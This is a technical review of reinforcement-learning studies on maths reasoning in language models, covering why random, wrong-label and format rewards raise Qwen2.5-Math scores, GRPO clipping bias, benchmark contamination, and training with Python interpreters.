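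| Code → prose | 160 | 58.1% | 78.1% | 22% | 8.6% |
| Prose → code | 72 | 27.8% | 77.8% | 25% | 58.3% |
| Prose → prose | 103 | 28.2% | 88.3% | 43% | 21.4% |

Under the correctness reward, the model answered 144 more problems correctly after 150 steps. Only 36 of these (25%) came from switching from prose to code, while the largest share, 62, came from questions the model answered in prose both times. Under the other four rewards, the switch to code accounts for about 67% of the gain on average, which raises the overall figure to 58.3%. That figure therefore mostly describes training with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness, and it is a poor summary of ordinary training.

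The figure for Qwen2.5-7B needs a different caution. Before training, this model seldom answered in prose, and only 15 of its prose answers were wrong, while its average total gain was about 153 problems. At least 90% of the gain therefore had to come from problems that started in code, whatever the cause. Almost none of the gain (0.2%) came from problems that stayed in code, which is more informative.

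None of these shares measures the effect of switching alone, because a problem that moves from code to prose counts as a success for switching even if the model's prose improved a great deal in the meantime. The two-strategy calculation can roughly separate the two effects. With fixed success rates, a model does best by using its better strategy every time. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that means using code on every problem and scoring 60.9%, which is 11.5 points above the start. Its actual score at step 150 was 78.2%, a gain of 28.8 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 61.5%, but the average gain of 30.6 points took it to about 72%.

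Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Mirage or Method?* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. Training with a correct reward raised the model's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 71.0%.

These ceilings are not strict. A model could beat them by learning which strategy suits each question, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B is estimated from few prose answers. But forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin every response with Python gave 64.4%, close to the ceiling and far below 78.2%. On this evidence, a change in how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses code accounts for less than half of its gain from the correct reward. The rest came from getting more answers right within a strategy, which may include basic improvements such as finishing the response and putting the answer in the expected format.

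### Rewarding Python and forbidding it

The evidence so far is only that the code share and accuracy change together. Shao and colleagues also deliberately changed the code share through the reward, which is a better test of cause and effect.

One experiment rewarded responses solely for containing the string "python", regardless of whether the answer was correct. In the two-strategy calculation, code then always earns 1 and prose always earns 0, so the gap is 1 and the starting gradient for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 0.228, three times as large as under the correctness reward. Within 20 steps, the model was using code in more than 99% of its responses. Its accuracy and that of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also rose, by at least as much as when the researchers forced the Python opening, but other models improved little.

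This result is good evidence that writing more code helps the Math models, because the reward did not depend on correctness. It is weaker evidence about the models that never wrote code. They may never have produced a response that earned the reward, so a flat score may mean that their code share never changed. The reward also required only the word, not a program.

The researchers then did the reverse. They combined their other rewards with a ban, so that a response had to meet the original condition and also contain no "python". The effects depended on the model and on the original reward:

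- In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward still produced gains under the ban. A reward for putting any answer in a box stopped working. A reward for matching a wrong answer worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder competition problems.
- Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, whose code was worse than their prose, often did better with the ban than without it. OLMo2-7B-SFT had lost accuracy under the box reward and the wrong-answer reward, but with the ban it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points.
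- Qwen2.5-1.5B gained about as much with the ban as without it.

For the correctness reward, the most important of these results is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve on mathematics without writing any code. This is consistent with the large contribution from problems that it answered in prose both before and after training. The box reward does not measure correctness, and its benefit in this model seems to have depended on code.

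Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote no code in Shao and colleagues' first measurement. If it also wrote none during training, every response would have satisfied the ban and the combined reward would have been identical to the original, which would be enough to explain the similar gains. Shao and colleagues find the result puzzling and conjecture that this model is better at code reasoning than Qwen2.5-7B.

Training can also make a model write code more often without making it rely on that code. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) reports this for the task of finding the longest increasing subsequence, the longest run of rising numbers left after deleting some entries from a list. The base model wrote Python in 35.1% of its responses. After training with a reward for both the answer and its format, it did so in 100%, but it did not work through the program step by step to get the answer. A model trained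 with a reward for the answer alone soon wrote much shorter responses and reached similar accuracy, so the format reward changed how the responses looked but had little effect on how often they were right.

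## Why code use and scores rise under random or wrong rewards

Random rewards raised both the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that used code and its score on MATH-500. A correctness reward moves a model towards code or prose, whichever is right more often, but a random reward should not move it either way, because code and prose earn it equally often. The two rises may have different causes. A bias in the training algorithm could make the model write more code without improving its answers, and a model could recall memorised answers without writing code.

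### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps under five rewards and kept everything else the same. Each reward gives a response either 1 or 0:

- Correct answer: 1 if the final answer matches the true one.
- Majority vote: 1 if the final answer matches the model's own most common answer, which the researchers found by sampling 64 responses to each question before training.
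- Wrong label: 1 if the final answer matches a label that is known to be wrong. The researchers kept only the training questions whose majority answer was wrong, and used that answer as the label.
- Random: 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the response contains.
- Format: 1 if the response puts anything at all in the box for the final answer.

Before training, the model scored 49.4% and used code in 65.0% of its responses.

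| Reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) | Score at step 150 | Code share at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.2% | 47.4% |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Wrong label | 24.1 | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| Random | 21.4 | 65.0% | 82.0% |
| Format | 13.8 | 71.4% | 93.2% |

The random reward produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct labels. The ranking of the rewards depends somewhat on when training stops, since the format run had gained 22.0 points by step 150 and then lost about eight. The code share reached about 90% within 15 steps under most of the rewards, while under the random reward it climbed more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

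Most of the faulty rewards still carry some information. Many majority-vote labels are presumably right, so the majority-vote reward resembles the correct one with some errors. The format reward favours code if code responses end with a boxed answer more often than prose responses do. This is plausible because responses with code are less likely to get stuck repeating themselves, and it fits the earlier finding that the format reward stopped working when the researchers banned Python.

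It is more surprising that the wrong-label reward helps, because it gives nothing for a correct answer. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons it might. Many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so the reward may reinforce mostly sound reasoning. A response also has to finish and state an answer that the software can read before it can match any label, so the reward partly works like the format reward. A further reason is that the labels are the model's own most common answers, so the reward favours responses the model already tended to give.

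None of these explanations applies to a coin toss, which is why the random reward has attracted most of the argument.

### Other models and newer problems

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, OLMo2-7B with and without instruction tuning, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. The two Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only under the correct reward. The Llama models gained little from the spurious rewards and sometimes got worse, although Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained from informative rewards.

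Random rewards work on Qwen2.5-Math but not on the general Qwen2.5 models. The usual summary, that spurious rewards work on Qwen and fail elsewhere, is fair for wrong-label and format rewards but too broad for random ones.

The effect is also weaker in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model. The 1.5B version began to gain from random rewards only after about 100 steps, and it gained only 4.9 points on AMC, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. Shao and colleagues conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that a spurious reward can bring out. The starting code share may also matter. The 1.5B model wrote code in 53.6% of its responses, so it had a much weaker tendency towards code for training to amplify.

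Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT are a useful check because their code was worse than their prose, so amplifying their main habit should not help them. The correct and majority-vote rewards lowered the code share of both models, while the wrong-label reward lowered it only in Qwen2.5-7B. The random reward did not steer either model away from code, as one would expect, because it contains no information about which strategy is better.

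Two published training methods showed the same split between model families, working on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failing on the others. One rewards agreement with the majority answer on unlabelled test questions. The other trains on a single correctly labelled example, and it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points. Models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, including two Qwen Instruct models, improved little under nearly any reward.

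The gains also depend on the age of the test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder competition, and its 2025 problems appeared after every model in the study was released. On the 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct labels, 10.3 from the format reward and 10.2 from each of the wrong-label and random rewards. On the 2025 problems, correct labels were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers suggest that the newer problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining. Each exam has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions, and the researchers treat differences under two points as possible noise.

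### Why a coin toss has no direction on average

The advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero. A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so every response in the group has the same expected advantage, which must be zero. On average, then, a random reward doesn't push the probability of any response up or down.

Random rewards can't help merely because most of the responses they reward happen to be good, since the penalised responses are just as likely to be good. If 65% of a model's responses contain code, then code appears in about 65% of both the rewarded and the penalised responses.

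Although the average update is zero, individual updates can still change the model. In any one group, the code responses may by chance receive more reward, and training then makes code a little more likely until another group has the opposite effect. To test how much the reward probability mattered, Shao and colleagues also trained the model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. With a probability of 0 nothing changed, because every reward equals the group mean. The others all raised the score by 15 to 20 points after an initial period of fluctuation, though at different speeds.

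The run that rewarded responses with a probability of 0.001 is the most surprising. Each step used 16 responses to each of 64 questions, or 1,024 in total, so on average about one response per step earned a reward. Groups without a rewarded response did not affect the update. Whatever raised the score in that run therefore acted through about one question per step.

### What clipping does to a random reward

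Shao and colleagues look for the missing direction in GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO samples a batch of responses and then updates the model several times on that batch, eight times in their set-up. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the response. Before the first update, r is 1 for every token. By the later updates, the earlier ones have changed the model, and r may be higher or lower. For a token in a response with advantage A, GRPO maximises

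min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

where clip(r) is r held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. When A is positive, the push stops once r exceeds 1 + ε. When A is negative, it stops once r falls below 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits look like this:

| Probability when sampled | Upward pushes stop above | Downward pushes stop below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.02 (impossible) | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

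Within one batch, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before the upward push stops, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. These limits are not strict, since the last update may overshoot and updates to other tokens can carry a probability past its limit. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards what the model already tends to do, which training strengthens even when the reward is random.

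#### Which way the leftover push points

Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average, so they cancel as long as r stays within the clipping limits. Outside those limits, clipping removes the pushes in one direction, leaving only those in the other.

| Token's ratio r | Pushes that clipping removes | Average push that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Downward | Up |
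| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | None | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | Upward | Down |

The remaining push always moves the token's probability back towards its value when the model sampled it. Shao and colleagues derive this result and conclude that clipping discourages the model from leaving the permitted range. In the next part of the same appendix, they argue that clipping makes likely tokens more likely.

These claims conflict unless the push back is stronger on one side than on the other. Their example is a token with probability 0.85, which can never reach its upper limit, so clipping can only push it up. But that push begins only after the probability has fallen below 0.68, and it only helps the probability recover toward 0.85, not rise above it.

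Rare tokens give a better reason to expect a bias. A token with probability 0.02 easily reaches its limits of 0.024 and 0.016. If training could adjust each token's logit separately, the push on this token would be proportional to r(1 − p), where p is its current probability and r is p divided by 0.02. The downward push at the upper limit (about 1.17) would therefore be about one and a half times as strong as the upward push at the lower limit (about 0.79). On balance, rare tokens should lose probability to likely ones, but by less than the table of limits suggests.

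Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion through a more general analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a simplified model, they prove that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it if one token dominates at most positions. That condition holds well for trained language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before reinforcement learning. In a network with untrained weights, where the probabilities are nearly uniform, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

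They also checked the result in a real network. After one ordinary update to Qwen2.5-3B, they made four copies and gave each the same second update with a different clipping setting: no limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. The upper limit reduced entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. With both set at 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect, so training on random rewards makes the model more predictable. Park and colleagues found this fall in entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

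Clipping probably does favour existing habits, though not quite for the reason Shao and colleagues give. Entropy falls in every model family but scores don't rise in all of them, so becoming more predictable is not enough to improve a model.

#### From likely tokens to more code

This result does not by itself explain a higher code share. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B has about a 65% chance of using code on every question, making it more predictable should push it towards code on all of them. If it instead almost always uses code on some questions and almost never on others, making it more predictable should not move the second group from prose to code.

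In the random-reward run, the model answered 175 of the 500 test problems in prose before training, and by step 150 it had switched to code on 142 of them. This is consistent with the model already leaning towards code on most questions. But it consistently wrote prose for reworded versions of the base-six problem, so its chance of using code varies with the question. A shift on the questions where it leaned towards code may have carried over to the rest through the shared parameters. Sampling many responses to each question before training would show which explanation is right.

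### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping directly by training on random rewards without it. In three separate runs, they removed the clipping term from the loss, raised the number of responses per update to 1,024, and cut the number of questions per batch to eight. Each of the two batch-size changes leaves only one update per batch, so r is always 1 and clipping never takes effect. Over 650 steps, the run with clipping increased its code share and gained about 21 points, while the three runs without clipping improved on neither measure.

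The average token probability also rose during training with clipping and stayed nearly flat without it. This supports the idea that clipping makes the model more predictable, but it does not show that greater predictability raised the code share.

Repeating the runs with different random seeds made the result less clear. With the clipping term removed, some seeds reached high scores and others did not, and the average showed no meaningful gain. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so their scores might not have risen because they trained less. The runs without clipping did not have that problem, but their results varied most between seeds.

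Chance alone could produce such variation. Suppose random updates move the code share up and down with no average trend until it settles near 0% or 100%. A share that starts at 65% would then end near 100% in 65% of runs and near 0% in the other 35%. Real training will not follow this rule exactly, but the example shows how a model could adopt code almost completely with one seed and abandon it with another, without any bias in the algorithm. Clipping would then make near-complete adoption more reliable, but it would not be the only possible cause.

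The run with a reward probability of 0.001 is also hard to explain by clipping. Clipping affects a response only if earlier updates on the same batch have already changed its token probabilities. When only about one question per batch produces a gradient, earlier updates usually won't have changed them, unless the optimiser carries momentum from previous batches.

### The argument that clipping is too weak

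In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping does not cause the gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in several runs with and without clipping, using the same training questions, group size, learning rate and clipping ratio as Shao and colleagues. Scores often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of this model's tokens on average, and never more than 0.2%. For their theoretical argument, they split GRPO's objective into the part that would be there without clipping and the correction that the upper limit adds. They derived that, with 4,096-token responses and the settings from training, the average size of the unclipped part is at least 17 times that of the correction. They concluded that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

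The ratio is less decisive than it looks because it measures size but not direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction from one update to the next. Noise of size 17 adds up to about 17 × √n after n updates, while a push of size 1 that always pointed the same way would add up to n. The push would catch up after 17², or 289, updates, which is about 36 steps at eight updates per step. The actual ratio may be much larger than 17, and the clipping push surely does not always point the same way, so it might never catch up within a run, but the bound alone does not rule out that it could.

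Clipping could matter even if it affects only one token in a thousand, provided that token determines whether the model writes code or prose. A token with a probability above 0.83 cannot exceed the upper clipping limit, and most tokens in a response are that likely. Upper clipping therefore acts only where the model is less sure what comes next, and the start of a program may be one such place.

The training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping account, since improvement without clipping shows that clipping is not necessary. Shao and colleagues also saw improvement without clipping in some seeds. The disagreement is about how often this happens and whether clipping makes it more likely, and the handful of noisy runs in each study cannot settle that. Differences in set-up could also contribute. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to put the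 final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues list it in their default prompt.

A third team, Oertell and colleagues, found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Chen and colleagues point out that this team limited responses to 1,024 tokens, used different training questions, halved the batch size and used a learning rate one-fifth as large. A model that needs a long period of undirected change before it improves might show no improvement at that learning rate.

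Chen and colleagues largely agree with Park and colleagues about entropy. In their runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Scores could improve in both cases, so they see no fixed link between entropy and performance. They describe clipping as a stabiliser that stops updates from becoming too large. Without it, the MATH-500 score of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed when the model's gradients exploded around step 150.

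Shao and colleagues have become more confident in the clipping explanation. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they write that they "show" a clipping bias that can amplify habits from pretraining. The evidence supports a bias towards predictable responses, but it is less clear that this bias raised the code share from 65% to 95.6%.

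### How more code turns into a higher score

The rise in code share, whatever its cause, explains part of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Shao and colleagues' figures for the random-reward run at step 150 break down as follows.

| Before → after training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code → prose | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
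| Prose → code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Prose → prose | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Under the random reward, problems where the model switched from prose to code account for 64 of the 78 extra correct answers, compared with 36 of 144 under the correct reward. Accuracy fell slightly on problems where the model used code both times, so the random reward does not seem to have improved its programs. The score of 65.0% is also very close to the 64.4% that the untrained model reached when the researchers made it start with a sentence about Python.

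By the end of the run, however, the score had risen 21.4 points to 70.8%. Switching to code on every problem would account for at most 11.5 of those points, as calculated earlier, so about ten points need another explanation.

Less repetition may explain some of the score gains. Shao and colleagues tested a reward that gives 1 to every response unless some string repeats more than ten times in it. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models, but the other models improved little or got worse. A process that makes a model more predictable could also reduce repetition, if the model usually finishes its responses and only sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. The other habits that a random reward amplifies may matter as much as code, but no one has listed them.

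### The role of model strength

Chen and colleagues explain the rise in scores without referring to code use. They think random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions, because such models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by mistake.

They make this precise with a quantity that they call damage. A correct reward gives the correct responses in a group a certain total advantage, before division by the standard deviation. Damage is how much of that total the coin toss takes away. For a group of G responses of which n are correct, the average damage is

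n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. The variance is 1 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why scores fluctuate a lot in models that start near 50% and much less in models that start near 70%. They also show that, as a model gets stronger, less of the damage comes from cases where rewarded wrong responses outnumber unrewarded correct ones.

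The theory shows why noise is less likely to harm a strong model, but not why noise would improve it. The total advantage that a correct reward would have given is n(G − n) / G, the same as the average damage, so on average the coin toss removes all of that advantage, whether the model is strong or weak. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from a correct reward. The formula also gives a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 the same average damage as one with 14, but no one expects random rewards to help the weaker model.

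The experiments are more persuasive. When trained on random rewards with clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the effect is not confined to Qwen2.5-Math. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. On harder training questions from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved steadily at first. These results fit the idea that the effect depends on how strong a model is relative to its training questions.

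Only part of this evidence applies to base models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B had already been trained to write long chains of reasoning, and Shao and colleagues found that base Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. The main results cover accuracy, entropy and clipping, but not the code share. They are good evidence that a random reward can raise a score by strengthening a habit other than writing code, but they don't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes more code.

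### Contaminated test questions

Contamination could also explain the rise in scores. If a model has memorised a benchmark, training that makes its outputs more predictable could lead it to give the memorised answer more often.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied the missing part of 54.60% of the questions, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.80%. A model is unlikely to do this for so many questions without having seen them, so the result is strong evidence that the questions were in Qwen's training data. It is weaker evidence that Qwen memorised the answers or worked solutions.

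The same study trained models with a coin-toss reward, an inverted reward that gives 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones, and a reward for matching a wrong majority answer. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This agrees with the small gains Shao and colleagues found on AIME 2025. Together, the two results make it hard to interpret the MATH-500 gains as general improvement in mathematics.

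They do not show that memorised answers produced those gains, because the problems in a new benchmark may differ from MATH-500 in other ways. If the new problems rarely prompt Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write code, or if the model predicts its programs' output badly on them, then switching to code would not help there. Measuring the code share on the clean benchmark would help tell these explanations apart.

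Some details are also hard to explain by simple recall. Most of the gain under random rewards came from problems where the model started to write programs, which it would not need to do to repeat a memorized answer. In the base-six example, the model answered the original MATH-500 question wrong and a reworded version right. Contamination could still explain the habit of writing code if the leaked material paired questions with Python solutions, as Lambert suspects. That would help to explain the 65% starting share, but something else in training would still have to raise that share.

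Chen and colleagues' two replies to the contamination account both have weaknesses. First, they argue that their training questions do not overlap with the datasets listed in Qwen's report. But the objection concerns the test questions, and the list covers data for instruction tuning, which the base model did not go through. One of the listed datasets, NuminaMath, is a large collection of competition problems. Second, they point to the gains of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they describe its base model and teacher as contaminated on MATH-500 too. Their result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful because it suggests that a contaminated model does not always gain from random rewards.

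*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on spurious rewards switches a model from reasoning to memorised answers through two groups of layers, the "Functional Anchor" and the "Structural Adapter". To choose questions for its tests, the study treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

That rule assumes much of what the study sets out to show. A model can start to answer a question correctly without recalling it, because it now finishes its response, puts the answer in a box or writes a program instead of weak prose. Under this rule, most of the 64 extra correct answers from problems that moved to code in the random-reward run above would count as leaked. Training may well change the model's behaviour in those layers, but the label does not establish that the behaviour is recall. Choosing questions that the model can complete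 from their first 60% would be a better test.

### Low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers on reinforcement learning often measure the untrained model under poor conditions, which can inflate the reported gain. After 300 steps of training on random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only two points higher than the untrained model did with the Latin placeholder text as its prompt, so changing the prompt could have produced much of the gain.

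The training runs with other prompts support this view. Shao and colleagues found that models trained with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" label and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt reached similar final scores, although they started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% respectively. If random rewards raised all three to about 70.8%, the gain would be 21 points with the default prompt and under 8 with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. The second figure is approximate because the final scores were only similar. The difference still suggests that the headline gain reflects recovery from a bad prompt as well as any effect of training.

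With the same prompt before and after training, the score still rose, so something in training must have caused the increase. The prompt results also cannot explain why the code share rose to 95.6%, because the code share under the other prompts is unknown.

In the version of their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and running spurious rewards as a control. For ToRL, that control would mean training Qwen2.5-Math with a working interpreter and a coin-toss reward. Any rise in code share would show how much of ToRL's increase could have happened without information about which answers were correct.

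## Whether executed code and search calls replicate across model families and sizes

Several teams connected models to a Python interpreter or a search engine and rewarded them for correct answers, which shows whether the result holds for different starting models. Tool use grew in most but not all of these runs, and nearly every model came from the Qwen family. None of the studies that gave a base model a working tool ran a coin-toss control.

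### Three attempts with a Python interpreter

In ToRL, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math base models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The code share rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, though they do not state which model size this result is for. Every training prompt asked the model to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs".

Their software also relied on Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to follow a program, unprompted, with the heading of an output block, as the model did in the distance example. The software ran a program only when this heading came after it, so it would never have run programs from a base model that didn't write the heading.

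*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) introduces a similar method, ZeroTIR, and applies it to the general Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. It trains them with two reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and Reinforce++, which does without that network. After training, the 7B model wrote code in 89% of its responses, compared with 83% for the 7B version of ToRL.

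The ZeroTIR paper argues that starting from a model with existing tool skills hides how those skills develop, and it used the general Qwen2.5 models where ToRL used Qwen2.5-Math. But Shao and colleagues found that the general 7B model wrote code more often before training than the math model did, at 92.2% against 65.0%. ZeroTIR's final code share of 89% therefore does not prove an increase. The training curves are better evidence, since the code share first dipped and then rose substantially. The paper calls the code use spontaneous but does not print the prompt, so readers cannot check how much information about Python it gave the model.

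In *Learning Autonomous Code Integration for Math Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 base model directly with reinforcement learning as a baseline for their own method, AutoCode. The model's accuracy improved steadily, but it used code in fewer than 5% of its responses. They conclude that learning tool use from scratch in this way is inherently inefficient.

| | ToRL | ZeroTIR | AutoCode's baseline |
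|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Math base | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 base |
| Parameters | 1.5B, 7B | 1.5B, 7B, 32B | Probably 7B |
| Prompt | Asks for programs | Not printed | Not printed |
| Code share at the start | 40% | Not given | Not given |
| Code share later | 80% after 100 steps, 83% at the end (7B) | 89% at the end (7B) | Under 5% |

### Why the runs may have diverged

The prompt is the most likely cause. Apparently the same base model wrote code almost every time in Shao and colleagues' test but stayed under 5% in AutoCode's baseline. Different prompts could plausibly produce a gap that large, given how much the prompt changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. AutoCode's design also supports this explanation, because Wang and colleagues had to start some responses with a sentence suggesting that Python might help in order to get enough responses with code. ToRL's prompt did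 this for every response.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* also shows that access to a tool does not ensure its use. When given an interpreter, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct used code in 95% of its responses and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in none. The math model had seen interpreter-assisted solutions during instruction tuning.

Two other explanations are possible. Wang and colleagues may have counted only programs that the interpreter ran, while Shao and colleagues counted any response with the word "python". Or the baseline may have often written code at first and lost the habit early in training, as Qwen2.5-7B did when Shao and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers without giving it an interpreter. The baseline's starting share of responses with code would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report it.

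If the share did start near 5%, the run may have been too short. By the two-strategy calculation, ToRL's rise from 40% to 80% in 100 steps implies that a model starting at 5%, with the same accuracy gap and step size, would need about 300 steps to reach 50%. At ToRL's 128 questions per step, that is about 39,000 questions. Wang and colleagues trained AutoCode on three passes through 7,000 questions, or 21,000 in all. If the baseline had a similar budget, its training would have ended before code became common.

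Wang and colleagues also trained a model on demonstrations and then with ordinary reinforcement learning. As training continued, the model moved towards using code either almost always or almost never on any given question. They describe this as a failure to explore. The two-strategy calculation also predicts this pattern for each question.

For each question, AutoCode samples eight responses with code and eight without, estimates which works better, and trains the model towards that choice as well as towards correct answers. This raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B from 60.4% to 71.4%. The model could learn to use code under a different training procedure, so the baseline's low share of code use does not mean that it lacked the ability.

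#### A small model that took off in two runs out of three

The smallest ZeroTIR model comes closest to showing tool use that grew from almost nothing. Shao and colleagues found no code in 500 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. ZeroTIR trained this model with PPO four times, each time with a different limit on interpreter calls per response. It measures code use with a "code ratio" that it does not define. Some values are above 1, so the ratio cannot be a share and is probably the average number of programs run per response.

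| Calls allowed | Code ratio | Average score on seven maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.073 | 10.3% |
| 4 | 2.161 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 4.090 | 17.2% |

With two calls allowed, the model hardly used the interpreter and scored no better than without it. With four or 20 allowed, it used the interpreter often and scored about six points higher.

If this model also almost never wrote code under ZeroTIR's prompt at the start of training, the successful runs are the best evidence in the three code studies that an outcome reward can turn rare tool use into a habit. They would not show that the reward created the ability, because the forced-Python test suggests that the base model could already write some useful programs. The run with two calls may have failed because the model had fewer chances to try again after an error, which made code less rewarding. Chance could also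 explain the failure, because each setting seems to have been run only once, and a rare behaviour may not appear early enough for the reward to reinforce it.

### Whether running the code reverses which strategy pays

Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it wrote code without running it than when it reasoned in prose, and training it with a correctness reward made it use code less often. ZeroTIR started from the same model but executed its code, and ended with code in most responses. Perhaps an interpreter makes code the better strategy by replacing invented outputs with real ones, but none of these teams set out to test this.

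A rough calculation shows that running the programs could plausibly have made Qwen2.5-7B's code answers as accurate as its prose answers. The model answered 461 problems with code and got 184 right. To match the 61.5% accuracy of its prose, it would have needed about 284, so running the programs would have had to correct about 100 of the 277 wrong answers, or 36%. An interpreter would have corrected the invented output in the base-six example, but nobody has published how many of the 277 wrong answers were of that kind. The 61.5% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 39 responses.

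*Agent RL Scaling Law* comes closest to a test. It trained the 7B model twice with PPO on the same questions, once with no interpreter calls and once with up to 20, then tested both models with an interpreter available. The model trained without calls had a code ratio of 0.143, and the model trained with them had a ratio of 3.490. If the ratio counts programs per response, at most about 14% of the first model's responses could have run any code. Training with real execution therefore seems to have moved the same base model in the opposite direction from training without it.

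The comparison is confounded because the researchers allowed the first model four calls in testing and the second model 20. The lower limit probably had little effect on the first model, which averaged far fewer than four calls, but the higher limit could have inflated the second model's ratio. The training prompts may also have differed, since a prompt for a run without tools doesn't need to mention them.

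The early dip in ZeroTIR's code share also fits the inference. The researchers suggest that the model's first programs were too poor to earn rewards, so prose would have earned more reward until the code improved.

Qwen2.5-Math shows a similar contrast. Its code share fell below its starting level in both Shao and colleagues' and Nguyen and colleagues' runs, which used a correctness reward and no interpreter. In ToRL, which provided an interpreter, the share reached 83%. ToRL also prompted the model to write programs and the other two runs did not, so the prompt could account for some or all of the difference.

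Whether running code beats reasoning in prose depends on the kind of problem. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team trained with PPO on the same questions but without tools, scored 82.2% on MATH-500 at 7B, compared with 80.2% for ZeroTIR. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, ZeroTIR solved 50.0% (15 problems) and Open-Reasoner-Zero 16.7% (five). An interpreter may help most where a program can search through many cases or do a calculation that is too long to write out.

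Researchers could test the inference directly with two experiments that use existing methods. They could run the programs that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B already writes and rescore the answers. They could then train the model from the same prompt with the interpreter on and off, and compare the code shares.

### How the models use the interpreter

In ZeroTIR, more than 90% of the correct responses that used code executed it only once, although the limit was much higher. The researchers think that early attempts at several calls received low rewards because the code was weak, which pushed the models towards writing a single good program. This is hard to reconcile with code ratios above 3, unless the wrong responses made many more calls or the ratio measures something else.

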